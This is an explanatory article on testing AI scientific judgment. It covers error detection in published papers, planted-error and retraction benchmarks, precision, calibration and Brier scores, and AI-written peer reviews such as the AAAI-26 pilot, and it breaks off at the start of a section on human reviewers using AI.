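# Where AI scientific judgment fails: error detection, experimental design and research taste

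## What is scientific judgment, and how is it tested in a machine?

Scientific judgment is the ability to tell a sound result from a flawed one, design a test that could prove an idea wrong, notice when data contradict a theory, and choose problems worth the effort. Researchers acquire it slowly and can put only part of it into words. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a position paper released as a preprint (a manuscript made public before peer review), mentions the experienced researcher who recognises a curve with the wrong shape, or a result that looks too clean, and cannot fully explain how.

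Attempts to give a machine some of this ability go back to 1965, when Feigenbaum, Lederberg and Djerassi developed DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from mass spectra. It generated candidate structures, compared each with the spectrum and eliminated those that did not match. Every step followed an explicit rule that a chemist could inspect. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) point out in the preprint *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* that current systems cannot be inspected this way, because their behaviour comes from statistical regularities learned in training. To find out how good these systems' judgment is, researchers have to set them tasks and score the results.

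### An example: the plate with a hidden joint

A task in *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026), a preprint from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, shows how judgment differs from knowing facts or running code. An AI system receives temperature readings from an experiment that heated the front face of a plate of unknown material, along with a simulator of heat flow through a plate made of one piece. It has to work out how well the material conducts heat.

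Knowing facts here means knowing what conductivity is and which equation governs it, and running code means fitting the simulator to the readings. Both can go well and produce a near-perfect-looking curve, but the resulting conductivity is still 12% too low because the plate contains a glued joint that the simulator leaves out. The only clue is that the small differences between the curve and the readings follow a pattern and reach about 25 times the measurement noise, whereas pure noise would scatter at random. Judgment means examining those differences, suspecting the simulator, and using the remaining experiments to place thermometers on either side of the joint, so that the conductivity can be estimated from the undisturbed material. It also means reporting a wide margin of error if none of that works.

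### The abilities that make up scientific judgment

Some of these abilities involve judging other people's work. *Finding errors* means spotting a miscalculated number, a conclusion that contradicts the paper's own table, or a missing sentence that readers need to assess the method. *Weighing sources* means trusting a retracted article or an invented citation less than a careful trial, and noticing when a question rests on a false premise.

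*Separating cause from correlation* largely means looking for confounders, which are third factors that influence both the supposed cause and the effect. For example, if coffee drinkers smoke more, coffee drinking will be correlated with lung cancer even if coffee is harmless. *Designing tests* applies the same skill to creating experiments. A good experiment would come out differently if the idea were wrong, and it has enough statistical power, the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists.

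*Revising beliefs* begins with a prior, which is what a person or model expects before seeing the data. An anomaly is an observation that the accepted explanation does not predict. Bisht and colleagues recall that in 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which the accepted theory of periodic crystals ruled out. His colleagues were hostile to the finding for years, but the pattern was real. It came from quasi-periodic crystals, and Shechtman received the Nobel Prize 29 years after the observation. Most anomalies turn out to be measurement mistakes, and it is hard to tell them from real discoveries. A simpler test for a machine is whether its answer is evidence-grounded, meaning that it changes in the right way when somebody changes the supplied data.

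*Knowing one's own reliability* means being confident where one is usually right and hesitant elsewhere. *Forecasting* applies the same discipline to future results, such as whether a published finding will hold up when another laboratory repeats the study. The last ability, *choosing problems*, or research taste, means picking problems and approaches that turn out to be worth pursuing. Software can already propose battery materials with almost any property a chemist asks for, but somebody still has to decide whether conductivity, stability or ease of manufacture is what currently holds the field back.

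Skill at one of these does not guarantee skill at another, and most tests therefore cover only one or two of them.

### The systems and the vocabulary of testing

A language model is a neural network trained first to predict the next word in text and then to answer questions and follow instructions. Examples are GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, reading the results and deciding what to do next. The scaffold is the software around the model, including its prompts, tools, memory and control loop. An agent's score always reflects both the model and the scaffold, as Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* stresses.

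The label "AI scientist" is looser. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a preprint, reserves it for systems that combine hypothesis, experiment, interpretation and revision with some autonomy. It uses "AI scientific assistant" for a system that supports such activities under close human direction.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A model's answer to the same task varies from run to run, so careful testers repeat each task several times. An agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts, for example, will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

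A model's knowledge cutoff is the date when its training data end. A model judge is a language model that grades the output of another model or a person. Model judges are cheap and can grade free text, but Anthropic advises testers to check them regularly against human graders.

### Where the right answer comes from

A test needs a right answer established independently of the system under test. Without one, the grader has to work out each answer itself and may be fooled by the same plausible mistakes as the system. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in the preprint *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 4,530 answers about solar cells, all of which they could check against a database. The judge graded 99.4% of the answers correctly when it had the answer key and 84.9% when it did not. The 84.9% overstates the judge's skill,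 because only about a fifth of the answers were right and a judge that rejected every answer would have scored almost 80%.

In the plate example, the right answer is known exactly because the "real" sample is a simulation with richer physics. Few questions of scientific judgment have such an answer, so testers usually rely on one of four substitutes for one.

**Planted errors** are mistakes that the tester deliberately inserts into a real paper, such as a swapped digit, a wrong operator in an equation, a reversed account of a cited article's conclusion, or the deletion of an essential sentence. The tester therefore knows in advance what the checker should find. But planted errors may not resemble natural ones. Litvak (2026), in the preprint *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, concedes that nobody knows how often each type of error occurs in published papers, so a checker could do well on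 an even mix of planted errors and still miss the ones that matter most. If a language model inserts the errors, it may also leave traces that give them away. The planted-error benchmark *FLAWS* (2025) had to be designed to avoid this problem.

The original paper probably had flaws of its own, so a complaint that matches no planted error could be a false alarm or could identify a real flaw. In the preprint *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) therefore also submit an unaltered copy of each paper and examine the complaints about it. This helps, but the unaltered copy may also have flaws, so each complaint still has to be checked.

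Journals correct papers, and in serious cases retract them, usually with a notice that gives the reason. A tester can give a model the original version and check whether it finds the error the notice describes. These errors are real, but they are not a representative sample, because someone had to notice each one and pursue it until the journal acted. The lack of a notice is also weak evidence that a paper used as a "sound" comparison is free of errors. Some retractions have causes that no reader could detect in the text, such as a dispute over authorship. Well-known cases may appear in the model's training data, in which case the test measures memory.

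**Expert ratings.** Specialist opinion is often the only test available for questions such as whether an idea is promising, and specialists disagree. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, compared reviewers' scores for 26,731 conference submissions and found that two reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They also found that scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own. A system that closely reproduces expert ratings may therefore have learned the experts' preferences as well as their knowledge.

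**Events after the knowledge cutoff.** If an experiment's result appeared after a model's knowledge cutoff, the model cannot have read it, so the result can be used to check the model's prediction. But the stated cutoff is imprecise. Developers publish it to tell users when answers may be out of date, and the preprint *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a model's knowledge may extend a few months further. The effective cutoff can also differ by topic, according to another preprint, *OracleProto* (2026). Telling the model to disregard what it knows does not solve this. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), also a preprint, describes models that avoid any mention of later facts while their forecasts still benefit from them. The questions also expire, because each new model has a later cutoff and may have read the answers.

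All four share a limit: a system can reach the right answer through luck or poor reasoning, such as ignoring half the evidence, and a score for the final answer alone does not show this. Ríos-García and colleagues therefore also examine the agent's recorded steps.

### Recall, specificity and precision

Suppose that a checker sorts papers into flawed and sound. Three numbers describe its performance:

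- Recall (also called sensitivity) is the share of flawed papers that it flags.
- Specificity is the share of sound papers that it rightly leaves unflagged.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are right.

A checker that flags every paper has 100% recall and zero specificity, so neither figure means much alone. An editor sees the checker's precision, the share of flagged papers that are flawed. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is how common flawed papers are. The table shows results for a checker with 90% recall and 90% specificity on two sets of 1,000 papers.

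| | 100 of 1,000 papers flawed | 10 of 1,000 papers flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed papers flagged (true flags) | 90 | 9 |
| Flawed papers missed | 10 | 1 |
| Sound papers flagged (false flags) | 90 | 99 |
| Sound papers left alone | 810 | 891 |
| Precision | 90 / 180 = 50% | 9 / 108 = about 8% |

The checker is identical in both columns. Where one paper in ten is flawed, half of its accusations are correct; where one in a hundred is flawed, eleven out of twelve are wrong. In general:

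precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Better recall would hardly help with the second pile. Even a checker that caught all ten flawed papers would have a precision of only about 9%, because the 99 false flags would remain. Raising precision to 50% at the original recall would require raising specificity from 90% to about 99.1%. A benchmark in which half the papers are flawed can therefore make a tool look far more useful than it would be on a journal's ordinary submissions.

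Recall and precision also apply to single errors within a paper. Recall is then the share of real errors that the checker finds, and precision is the share of its comments that are right. Testers can measure recall directly by planting errors. To measure precision, someone must verify every comment, which is slow and expensive, and many tests leave it out.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model attaches 70% confidence to each of a hundred statements and about seventy are true, it is well calibrated at that level. If only fifty are true, it is overconfident. When the answer is a range, as in the plate example, the equivalent check is coverage, which is how often the ranges contain the true value. Ranges given with 95% confidence should contain it about 95% of the time.

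The usual score for probabilities is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Over N forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Take a model that gives two studies a 90% chance of replicating, meaning that a repetition finds the same result:

- The first replicates: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
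- The second does not: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

The model's confident forecasts have a mean score of 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% both times.

If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster states p, the expected squared difference between forecast and outcome is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). This score is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q, so overstating or understating the chance makes it worse.

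A well-calibrated model can still be uninformative. If 40% of studies in a field replicate, a model that gives every study a 40% chance of replicating is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24, but its forecasts don't help an editor decide which studies to trust. A model that could separate the studies that replicate from those that don't would score much closer to zero.

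## Can language models find the errors in a scientific paper?

Current language models find far more planted errors than human reviewers did in the most direct comparison so far. Experts have confirmed most of the objective mistakes that one model reported in published machine-learning papers. Models are weaker at noticing what a paper leaves out, and some of the "errors" they report are choices that specialists disagree about.

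### Planted errors in clinical trial reports

In a 2008 study, 607 reviewers assessed three reports of clinical trials without knowing that the reports contained deliberate errors of method, such as faulty random assignment of patients to treatments. They found 27% of the errors. Ruslan Rust's group extended the experiment to 15 language models and released the results as a preprint on medRxiv in November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors and the weakest model found 53%, according to *Koniec błędów w pracach medycznych?*, an article on the Polish technology site GeekWeek. The models took between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes per manuscript.

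*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes another experiment in which human reviewers did poorly. Of ten major errors, the 203 people who took part caught roughly one in three, and 68% of them overlooked that the conclusions did not follow from the results. In a separate trial, short training packages improved reviewers' performance only modestly.

But the 27% may understate what the reviewers could have found. Reviewers advise an editor on whether to publish, and one fatal flaw is enough for a rejection, so a reviewer who sees that the randomisation went wrong may note that and stop reading closely. Rust's group acknowledges this, and Nihar Shah, a computer scientist who studies peer review, observes that a language model will not stop at the first flaw. A fairer comparison would ask people to list every flaw they can find. But a model that continues past the first flaw is useful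 to an editor who wants such a list, whatever the reason for the human score.

The 96% also measures only recall, so it does not show how many false alarms an editor would have to sort through. The 2008 study is old enough that descriptions of its errors may be in the models' training data. Memorization probably does not explain the whole score, because GeekWeek reports rates of up to 99% on more recent papers.

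### The planted errors that models miss

Models scored much lower on *FLAWS*, a benchmark from late 2025. Each of its 713 test cases is a peer-reviewed paper into which a language model inserted an error meant to invalidate one of the paper's main claims. The tested models could each name up to ten passages that might contain the error. GPT-5, the best of the five models, included the faulty passage in 39.1% of cases.

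GPT-5 is about a year older than Claude Opus 5.5, which accounts for some of the gap between 39% and 96%. The tasks also differ, because anyone who assesses a clinical trial knows to check the randomisation, whereas a *FLAWS* error can be anywhere in an argument specific to one paper. We would need to test the same models on both sets of papers to know how much of the gap comes from better models and how much from easier errors.

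In November 2026, Litvak tested newer systems, including leading general-purpose models and two commercial review tools, on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, because different systems miss different errors. Refine.ink, one of the commercial tools, caught the most errors that no other system found, although its cost per error was high. Running several systems is therefore an easy way to raise recall, but it also combines their false alarms, which Litvak did not count.

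All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from the paper. A model can compare a wrong number or a contradictory sentence with the rest of the paper. A deletion leaves no text to compare, so a checker has to know what a paper of this kind should contain to notice it.

Errors about cited work are similarly hard to find because the evidence is in another document. Zubeldia and colleagues planted 45 citation errors in astrophysics papers and 45 in machine-learning papers. In astrophysics, a system called Skepthical, which retrieves and reads the cited papers, found 46.7% of the errors, while no other system found more than 26.7%. Skepthical had no such advantage in machine learning, where it found 53.3% and two reviewers built on a single language model found 57.8%.

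The three single-model reviewers found 47.4% of the errors in machine learning but only 16.7% in astrophysics. One possible reason is that the machine-learning errors were easier. Zubeldia and colleagues sorted the errors by what a checker would need to catch them. Familiarity with the field was enough for 14 of the 45 machine-learning errors but only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. For others, such as a changed number or a dropped condition, the checker needed the cited paper itself. If the machine-learning set had contained the same mix of errors as the astrophysics set, the reviewers would still have found 39.6%, so the mix explains about 8 points of the 31-point gap. Much of the rest probably comes from the models' greater familiarity with the machine-learning literature. If so, a model's skill at checking citations in one field is a poor guide to its skill in another.

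### Errors that authors and journals have admitted

Some researchers instead test models on papers that authors have withdrawn or journals have corrected. Such papers are scarce. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* puts retractions at about four per ten thousand published papers in 2018 and about twenty per ten thousand in 2022.

The repository arXiv is a richer source, because authors who withdraw a manuscript from it often explain why. The WithdrarXiv dataset pairs 14,000 withdrawn papers with these explanations. Zhang and Abernethy (2025) used withdrawn arXiv papers to build WithdrarXiv-Check, which tests whether a model can identify critical errors and unsound reasoning. They used models to grade the answers because experts in so many specialised topics are hard to recruit. OpenAI's o3 performed best among the mid-2025 models, which newer ones have since replaced.

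*When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, from May 2025, found that models were weak at this task. It introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 published papers from ten fields, containing 91 errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The benchmark's makers confirmed the errors with the original authors and human annotators. The best model, again o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported were real.

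That precision figure can understate how often a model's reported errors are real, because SPOT lists only about one error per paper and counts any other real mistake the model finds as a false positive.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) used human experts, instead of a fixed list of errors, to judge a checker built on GPT-5. The checker looks only for objective mistakes, such as factual inaccuracies and discrepancies between a paper's claims and its reported results, and ignores novelty, significance and writing quality. The experts examined 316 of the mistakes it had reported in published papers and upheld 263 of them (83.2%).

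The researchers then ran the checker on 2,500 randomly sampled papers from two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and the journal TMLR. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that the average number of mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. About one in six of the checker's flags is false, so if these averages count every flag, the checker found closer to 3.2 and 4.9 real mistakes per paper. The increase would still be 55% if the checker was equally reliable on old and new papers. Papers may have grown longer, for instance, which would leave more room for mistakes even if authors were no more careless.

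The contrast with SPOT is due partly to the newer model and partly to what each test counts. *To Err Is Human* counts any objective mistake, including a slip in a formula that affects nothing else. When a typical paper contains several of these, the high base rate raises a checker's precision. Mistakes that would force a retraction are much rarer, so a checker can be right about most of its flags and still be a poor guide to which papers are unsound. The 83.2% figure also doesn't measure how many mistakes the checker missed.

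### Rerunning the experiments

Reading a paper cannot reveal every error, because a table may match the text and still be wrong due to a bug in the code. Agents can check for such errors by downloading the code and data and repeating the work.

SAI Labs, a company that evaluates research, used AI agents to check the 168 papers that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted for oral presentation in 2026. The agents extracted each paper's main claims, downloaded the supporting materials, reran experiments where possible and compared the results with the published ones. They found at least five testable claims in 92 of the papers. Qazinform writes that the agents reproduced more than two of the claims in only 34 of these 92 papers. Inc. Russia gives the threshold as more than two claims in every five, which is stricter for a paper with many claims. Both report that the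 agents reproduced over 80% of the claims in eight papers.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the other 84 papers are wrong. A reproduction can fail because of the agent in several ways:

- It may misunderstand the claim and test a slightly different one.
- Where the paper does not specify a setting, it may pick one that the original researchers did not use.
- Its own code may contain a bug.
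- It may lack the computing power for the full experiment and run a smaller version, in which the effect is weaker or absent.
- It may treat an ordinary random difference between two training runs as a contradiction.

A paper can be at fault even when its result is correct. Pielke's *The Coming Replication Revolution* lists undocumented assumptions among the things to look for when a replication and the original disagree. An experiment that depends on an undocumented assumption may be sound but impossible to repeat from the published description.

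Small failure rates compound across claims. Suppose every claim in a paper is true and an agent reproduces a true claim 80% of the time. For a paper with five claims, reproducing more than 80% means reproducing all five. If the agent's failures are independent, it will do so in only about 33% of cases (0.8⁵), so about two-thirds of flawless five-claim papers would not meet the threshold. Interpreting the SAI Labs figures requires knowing how often the same agents succeed on papers that people have already reproduced.

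*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* mentions an agent that attempted selected calculations from 111 published papers in computational physics and raised substantive concerns about roughly two-fifths of them. Some of these concerns may turn out to be the agent's own mistakes, so they are only grounds for rechecking the papers. Odd Erik Gundersen, a computer scientist at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, also warns that AI tools make mistakes as people do, so people have to check their output, according to a report relayed by Young Journalists Club, an Iranian news agency.

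### The claim of 872 major errors in astrophysics

In November 2026 the entrepreneur Casey Handmer announced that he had used Claude Opus 5.5 to find 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. He said about 150,000 papers had been indexed and 50,000 audited. The computer scientist Greg Durrett, who works with astronomers, examined the claim and wrote a rebuttal, *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026), which begins with how the papers were screened.

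Software checked the 50,000 papers only superficially, looking for text typical of paper mills, leftover chatbot phrases, passages shared with other papers, retractions, and forgotten notes such as "TODO". It found very little. Claude examined the scientific content of only the 200 most cited papers and another 459 that Handmer added in a later pass. All 872 alleged errors come from these 659 papers, about 1.3% of the number the announcement described as audited. That averages 1.3 alleged major errors per paper, in a group that includes some of the most heavily used papers in the field.

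Durrett asked Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, to look at a few of the flags on papers he knew. The first concerned a 2015 paper by Ma, Hopkins and colleagues about the relation between a galaxy's mass and its metallicity, the proportion of its material made up of elements heavier than helium. The paper compares simulated galaxies with observed ones at different stages of cosmic history. Astronomers cannot measure metallicity directly in distant galaxies, so they infer it from the galaxies' light with a conversion formula, or calibration. Different calibrations give different values. Claude objected that the simulations matched the observations only because the paper mixed calibrations from different periods.

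Torrey thought it was perhaps generous to say that the simulations match the observations, but he said the paper has evidence for this and did not consider it an error. He also found the correction Claude proposed barely readable, and said it relied too heavily on a single calibration, which the field generally avoids because individual calibrations are known to be uncertain. Torrey had no obvious motive to protect the paper, since Durrett notes that Torrey co-wrote one of the articles criticising its claim.

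The fourth flag, which Durrett's rebuttal also disputes, concerned a 2018 paper by Hopkins, Wetzel and colleagues on representing exploding stars in galaxy simulations. The paper presents a method for passing an explosion's momentum to the surrounding gas. A simulation of a whole galaxy is too coarse to follow the early stages of the blast, so the method includes a correction, or boost, to account for them. Claude alleged that applying this boost separately to each neighbouring parcel of gas breaks the exact conservation of momentum that the paper claims.

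Anyone can add up the momentum before and after, so this flag looks more like a mathematical objection than the first one does. But the sum is conclusive only if the critic has understood what the paper claims to conserve, and at which step of the method. A model that misunderstands this can do the algebra correctly and still object to a claim the paper doesn't make.

Durrett concludes that the project used human time to correct the AI's errors, when it was supposed to use AI to correct human errors. His examples do not show what share of the 872 flags is wrong. Torrey looked at only a few, and he chose them because he knew the papers. To estimate the precision of the whole list, specialists would have to judge a random sample of flags, much as the experts did for *To Err Is Human*. Until somebody does this, nobody knows how many of Claude's 872 objections identify real errors.

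### Checks on mathematical papers

Mathematicians have had better experiences. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026), Alonso Castillo-Ramirez, a professor at the University of Guadalajara, reports using AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own areas of research. It flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed all five himself.

One of the papers was his own, from 2023. According to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol's output, the proof of Theorem 17 misdescribed certain transformations, but the theorem still seemed to hold once the description was corrected. His co-author had independently pointed out the same problem a few months earlier. Other flags were more serious and gave counterexamples to published theorems. A counterexample is an object that lacks a property the theorem claims for every object of that kind, and a single one proves the theorem false.

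Five out of five is a small sample. A tool whose flags were right only 55% of the time would get five out of five about once in twenty attempts. Castillo-Ramirez also points out that he does not know how many mistakes the AI missed in the papers where it found nothing.

In a larger study, MathArena, a project that tests AI systems on mathematics, had GPT-6.1 Sol pick out the central theorems in arXiv papers and look for concrete counterexamples to them. After a verification step, each counterexample was graded for severity. Tim Gehrunger, one of the researchers, reports the results in *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Proofs and Prompts.

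| Result for the paper | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 36% | 61% |
| The wording has a gap, but the intended meaning is clear | 28% | 22% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30% | 16% |
| A central claim needs reworking | 6% | 1.5% |

Most of the counterexamples exposed a loose statement or an error that was easy to repair. The share of papers with major errors fell sharply to 1.5% in the last two months, although that is only two of 137 papers. The earlier rate would have predicted eight, and chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference.

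Gehrunger thinks it likely that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found, as colleagues tell him they do before posting a manuscript. He also considers a more worrying explanation, that more of the recent papers contain AI-generated arguments, and a model may have more trouble finding the errors in those. The error rate could therefore have fallen because the papers improved or because their errors became harder for the same kind of software to detect. Mathematicians could find out which by checking a sample of the recent papers by hand.

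Authors in machine learning report similar benefits from checking papers before submission. According to Qazinform, 35% of 733 survey respondents who had submitted papers to ICML 2026 said that Google's Paper Assistant Tool had identified errors in their manuscripts, and 31% said its feedback led them to run additional experiments. Authors are well placed to judge such flags because they know best what their paper was supposed to say.

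### Definite errors and disputed choices

The mathematicians and Torrey faced different kinds of objection. Castillo-Ramirez gives the example of a model reporting that a lemma fails for n = 2 and showing why. He can verify this in a few minutes, whereas certifying every proof in the paper could take weeks. The model does the long search, so the person only has to do a short check, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

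Much the same is true of facts that someone can look up. Sebastian Pios, a theoretical chemist at Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, was using an AI model to predict the boiling points of molecules when some predictions disagreed with a reference database that chemists have relied on for about 75 years. At first he assumed that the model was wrong, and he could not have known otherwise from the disagreement alone. When he checked the original literature, he found that the mistakes were in the database, according to Inc. Russia.

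No lookup or calculation of this sort can settle whether the flag about galaxy metallicities is correct. Whether the simulations "match" the observations depends on which calibration one trusts and how close the agreement has to be, and specialists can reasonably differ on both. Torrey's objection also drew on knowledge of what his colleagues do in practice, which the paper under review may never mention.

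In autumn 2026 the economist Tyler Cowen shared an anonymous, AI-assisted audit that tried to separate defects from contested choices in 138 papers by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, whose estimates of the wealth of the richest Americans feature in debates about taxation. The audit listed 147 serious problems. Pielke reports that it classified 53 of them as major defects and 94 as major contested choices, so by the auditors' own account economists could disagree about nearly two-thirds of them. No finding overturned any paper's core result outright, but the headline magnitudes often did not hold up.

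Zucman called the audit an "AI hit job" and pointed out that it appeared six days before Californians voted on a billionaire tax. The auditors published their full findings but not their code or data, which makes even the 53 alleged defects harder for outsiders to check.

The distinction also limits what planted errors can test. A tester can plant a wrong number, a broken proof or a faulty randomisation, but not a disputed choice, because there is no agreed answer to score against. A model with 96% recall on planted errors may therefore still be unable to tell a mistake from a defensible decision. Any paper that models something complicated contains dozens of defensible decisions, and a language model that treats each one as a possible error will report them all.

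## How good are peer reviews written by language models?

Peer reviewers have to weigh errors as well as find them, since a wrong sign in an unused formula matters much less than a missing comparison with the best existing method. They also have to judge whether the result would matter to other researchers if it is right, and recommend a decision. A list of forty criticisms that doesn't separate the serious ones from the trivial ones leaves most of this work to the editor.

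Much of the evidence comes from computer science, where conferences publish full papers and receive more submissions than their reviewers can comfortably handle. AAAI, a major conference on artificial intelligence, received over 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. Many reviewers already use language models, with or without permission. Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, estimates that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-generated (cited in the preprint *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026).

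Readers often rate AI reviews above human ones. It is much less clear how often the criticisms in them are correct.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

In autumn 2025 the AAAI organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review, alongside at least two human reviews. The preprint *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. A language model examined each paper in five stages, covering its story (how it frames the problem), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run Python code to check calculations and could search the web for related work. It then combined its findings into a draft, checked the draft for unsupported claims and inconsistencies with the paper, and revised it. A final automated check flagged possible problems for a person to inspect. The reviews took less than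 a day to generate and cost under $1 per paper.

The system gave no score and recommended no decision, so the pilot tested only part of what a reviewer does.

Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about a single review. Of these, 2,009 were about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about the review on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews had the better average on six of nine criteria. The table shows the AI reviews' five largest advantages and all three disadvantages.

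| Criterion | Better average | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | AI | 0.67 |
| Raising points the reader had not considered | AI | 0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | AI | 0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | AI | 0.49 |
| Thoroughness | AI | 0.48 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | Human | 0.38 |
| Avoiding technical errors in the review itself | Human | 0.22 |
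| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | Human | 0.11 |

Some of these differences may come from who answered the survey. Authors returned 65% of the questionnaires about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. Authors also have more reason to resent a human review, because it came with a score that could get the paper rejected, and the AI reviews' advantages were indeed larger among authors than among committee members. Respondents also volunteered for the survey and knew which reviews were AI-generated.

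Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review raised concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said the review changed their evaluation of the paper.

In written comments, the most common complaint about the AI reviews was poor judgment of a paper's novelty, significance and impact. Biswas and colleagues found a related weakness when they ran the system on papers with planted errors. The stage that assessed significance caught 53% of the significance errors, but the final reviews mentioned only 45%, so the system detected some of these errors and then dropped them when selecting what to include.

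### Comparing reviews side by side

Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University took 134 human reviews of 124 papers, had Claude Opus write a matching review for each, and compared the pairs. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a service that pays academics to review drafts before they are submitted to a journal. According to King and Worthington, journal editors have called rapidPeer's reviews among the best they have seen. Times Higher Education reports that GPT-5.5, used as a judge, preferred the AI review in every pair. Three former editors of leading journals preferred it 87% of the time. King had expected the comparison to justify human reviewing.

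But the editors saw only ten pairs, chosen at random. If each editor judged all ten, 87% corresponds to 26 of 30 verdicts, and the three verdicts on each pair are not independent. Ten pairs are enough to suggest that these editors usually preferred the AI reviews, but they give only a rough idea of how often. Even if the AI reviews had won nine of ten independent comparisons, the result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

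The political scientist Musgrave, drawing partly on a critique he had Claude Opus 5.5 write, objects that the judges never saw the papers under review. They could tell whether a review was clear, detailed and well organised, but they could not directly check whether its criticisms were true or whether it had missed the main flaw. Model judges also tend to favour AI-written text, and King and Worthington ran no placebo test to rule this out. For example, they could have had a model rewrite the human reviews without changing the criticisms. If the rewrites had also beaten the originals, style would explain at least some of the preference.

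Musgrave also objects to the rubric the judges used. A review scores well on a rubric by covering every heading, whereas a good human reviewer may spend most of the report on the one or two problems that decide whether the paper is accepted. He still found Claude's critique useful, but he does not accept it as a substitute for human judgment.

### Scores and conference decisions

A numerical score is easier to test than a written review, because researchers can compare it with the conference's decision. ICLR is convenient for this because it also publishes the reviews of papers it rejects.

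Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in the preprint *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview score 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. The conference had rejected 100, accepted 100 as posters and chosen 100 for oral presentation, which it reserves for a small number of papers. All three models gave accepted papers a higher median score than rejected ones, but none gave oral papers a higher median than posters. GPT-5.4 and Claude both had medians of 4 for rejected papers, 6 for posters and 6 for oral papers, while Gemini's were 6, 8 and 8. The human medians rose from 4 for rejected papers to 5.3 for posters and 6.5 for oral papers.

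This comparison favours the human reviewers, because their scores helped to determine the decisions. The decisions are also unreliable. The NeurIPS organisers had some papers reviewed twice and found that about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the process had been repeated. Human review was better at rejecting weak papers than at ranking strong ones. The models may therefore have failed to pick out the oral papers because their judgment is poor, or because human reviewers are themselves inconsistent about which papers merit an oral.

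A score is also hard to interpret without knowing which model gave it. Gemini's median score for rejected papers was the same as the other two models' median score for accepted ones, so a conference that changed models would need a new acceptance threshold.

The models more often criticised missing comparisons with existing methods, while the human reviewers more often raised the cost of computation. If Pangram's estimate is roughly right, some of the "human" reviews were AI-generated, so the real difference may be larger. But two competent reviewers often raise different points. In an earlier study of GPT-4, a now outdated model, Liang, Zhang and colleagues found that its comments on papers from Nature journals overlapped with a human reviewer's by 31% on average, compared with 29% for two human reviewers.

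Scores may still help a conference find weak submissions. In the preprint *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, Georgantas (2026) tested AIPR, the author's own reviewing tool, on another sample of 300 ICLR 2026 submissions, half of them rejected. Running on GPT-5.4-mini, the tool scored an accepted paper higher than a rejected one about 82% of the time. On a subset of 100 papers, the figure was 87% with the larger GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 with only a one-paragraph prompt reached 80%, and the difference could be due to chance. The full tool's scores did vary less from run to run.

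ICLR had rejected 90% of the papers in the lowest-scoring fifth. Georgantas estimates that at the conference's actual acceptance rate, about 96% of the papers in such a group would be rejects. ICLR rejects about 73% of all submissions, so flagging papers at random would be right about 73% of the time. The lowest fifth also contained two of the sample's 50 oral papers. Georgantas therefore proposes using the score as a reason for a second look and leaving the decision to a person. How a manuscript is written can also sway an AI reviewer, regardless of the quality of the research.

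### When human reviewers use AI

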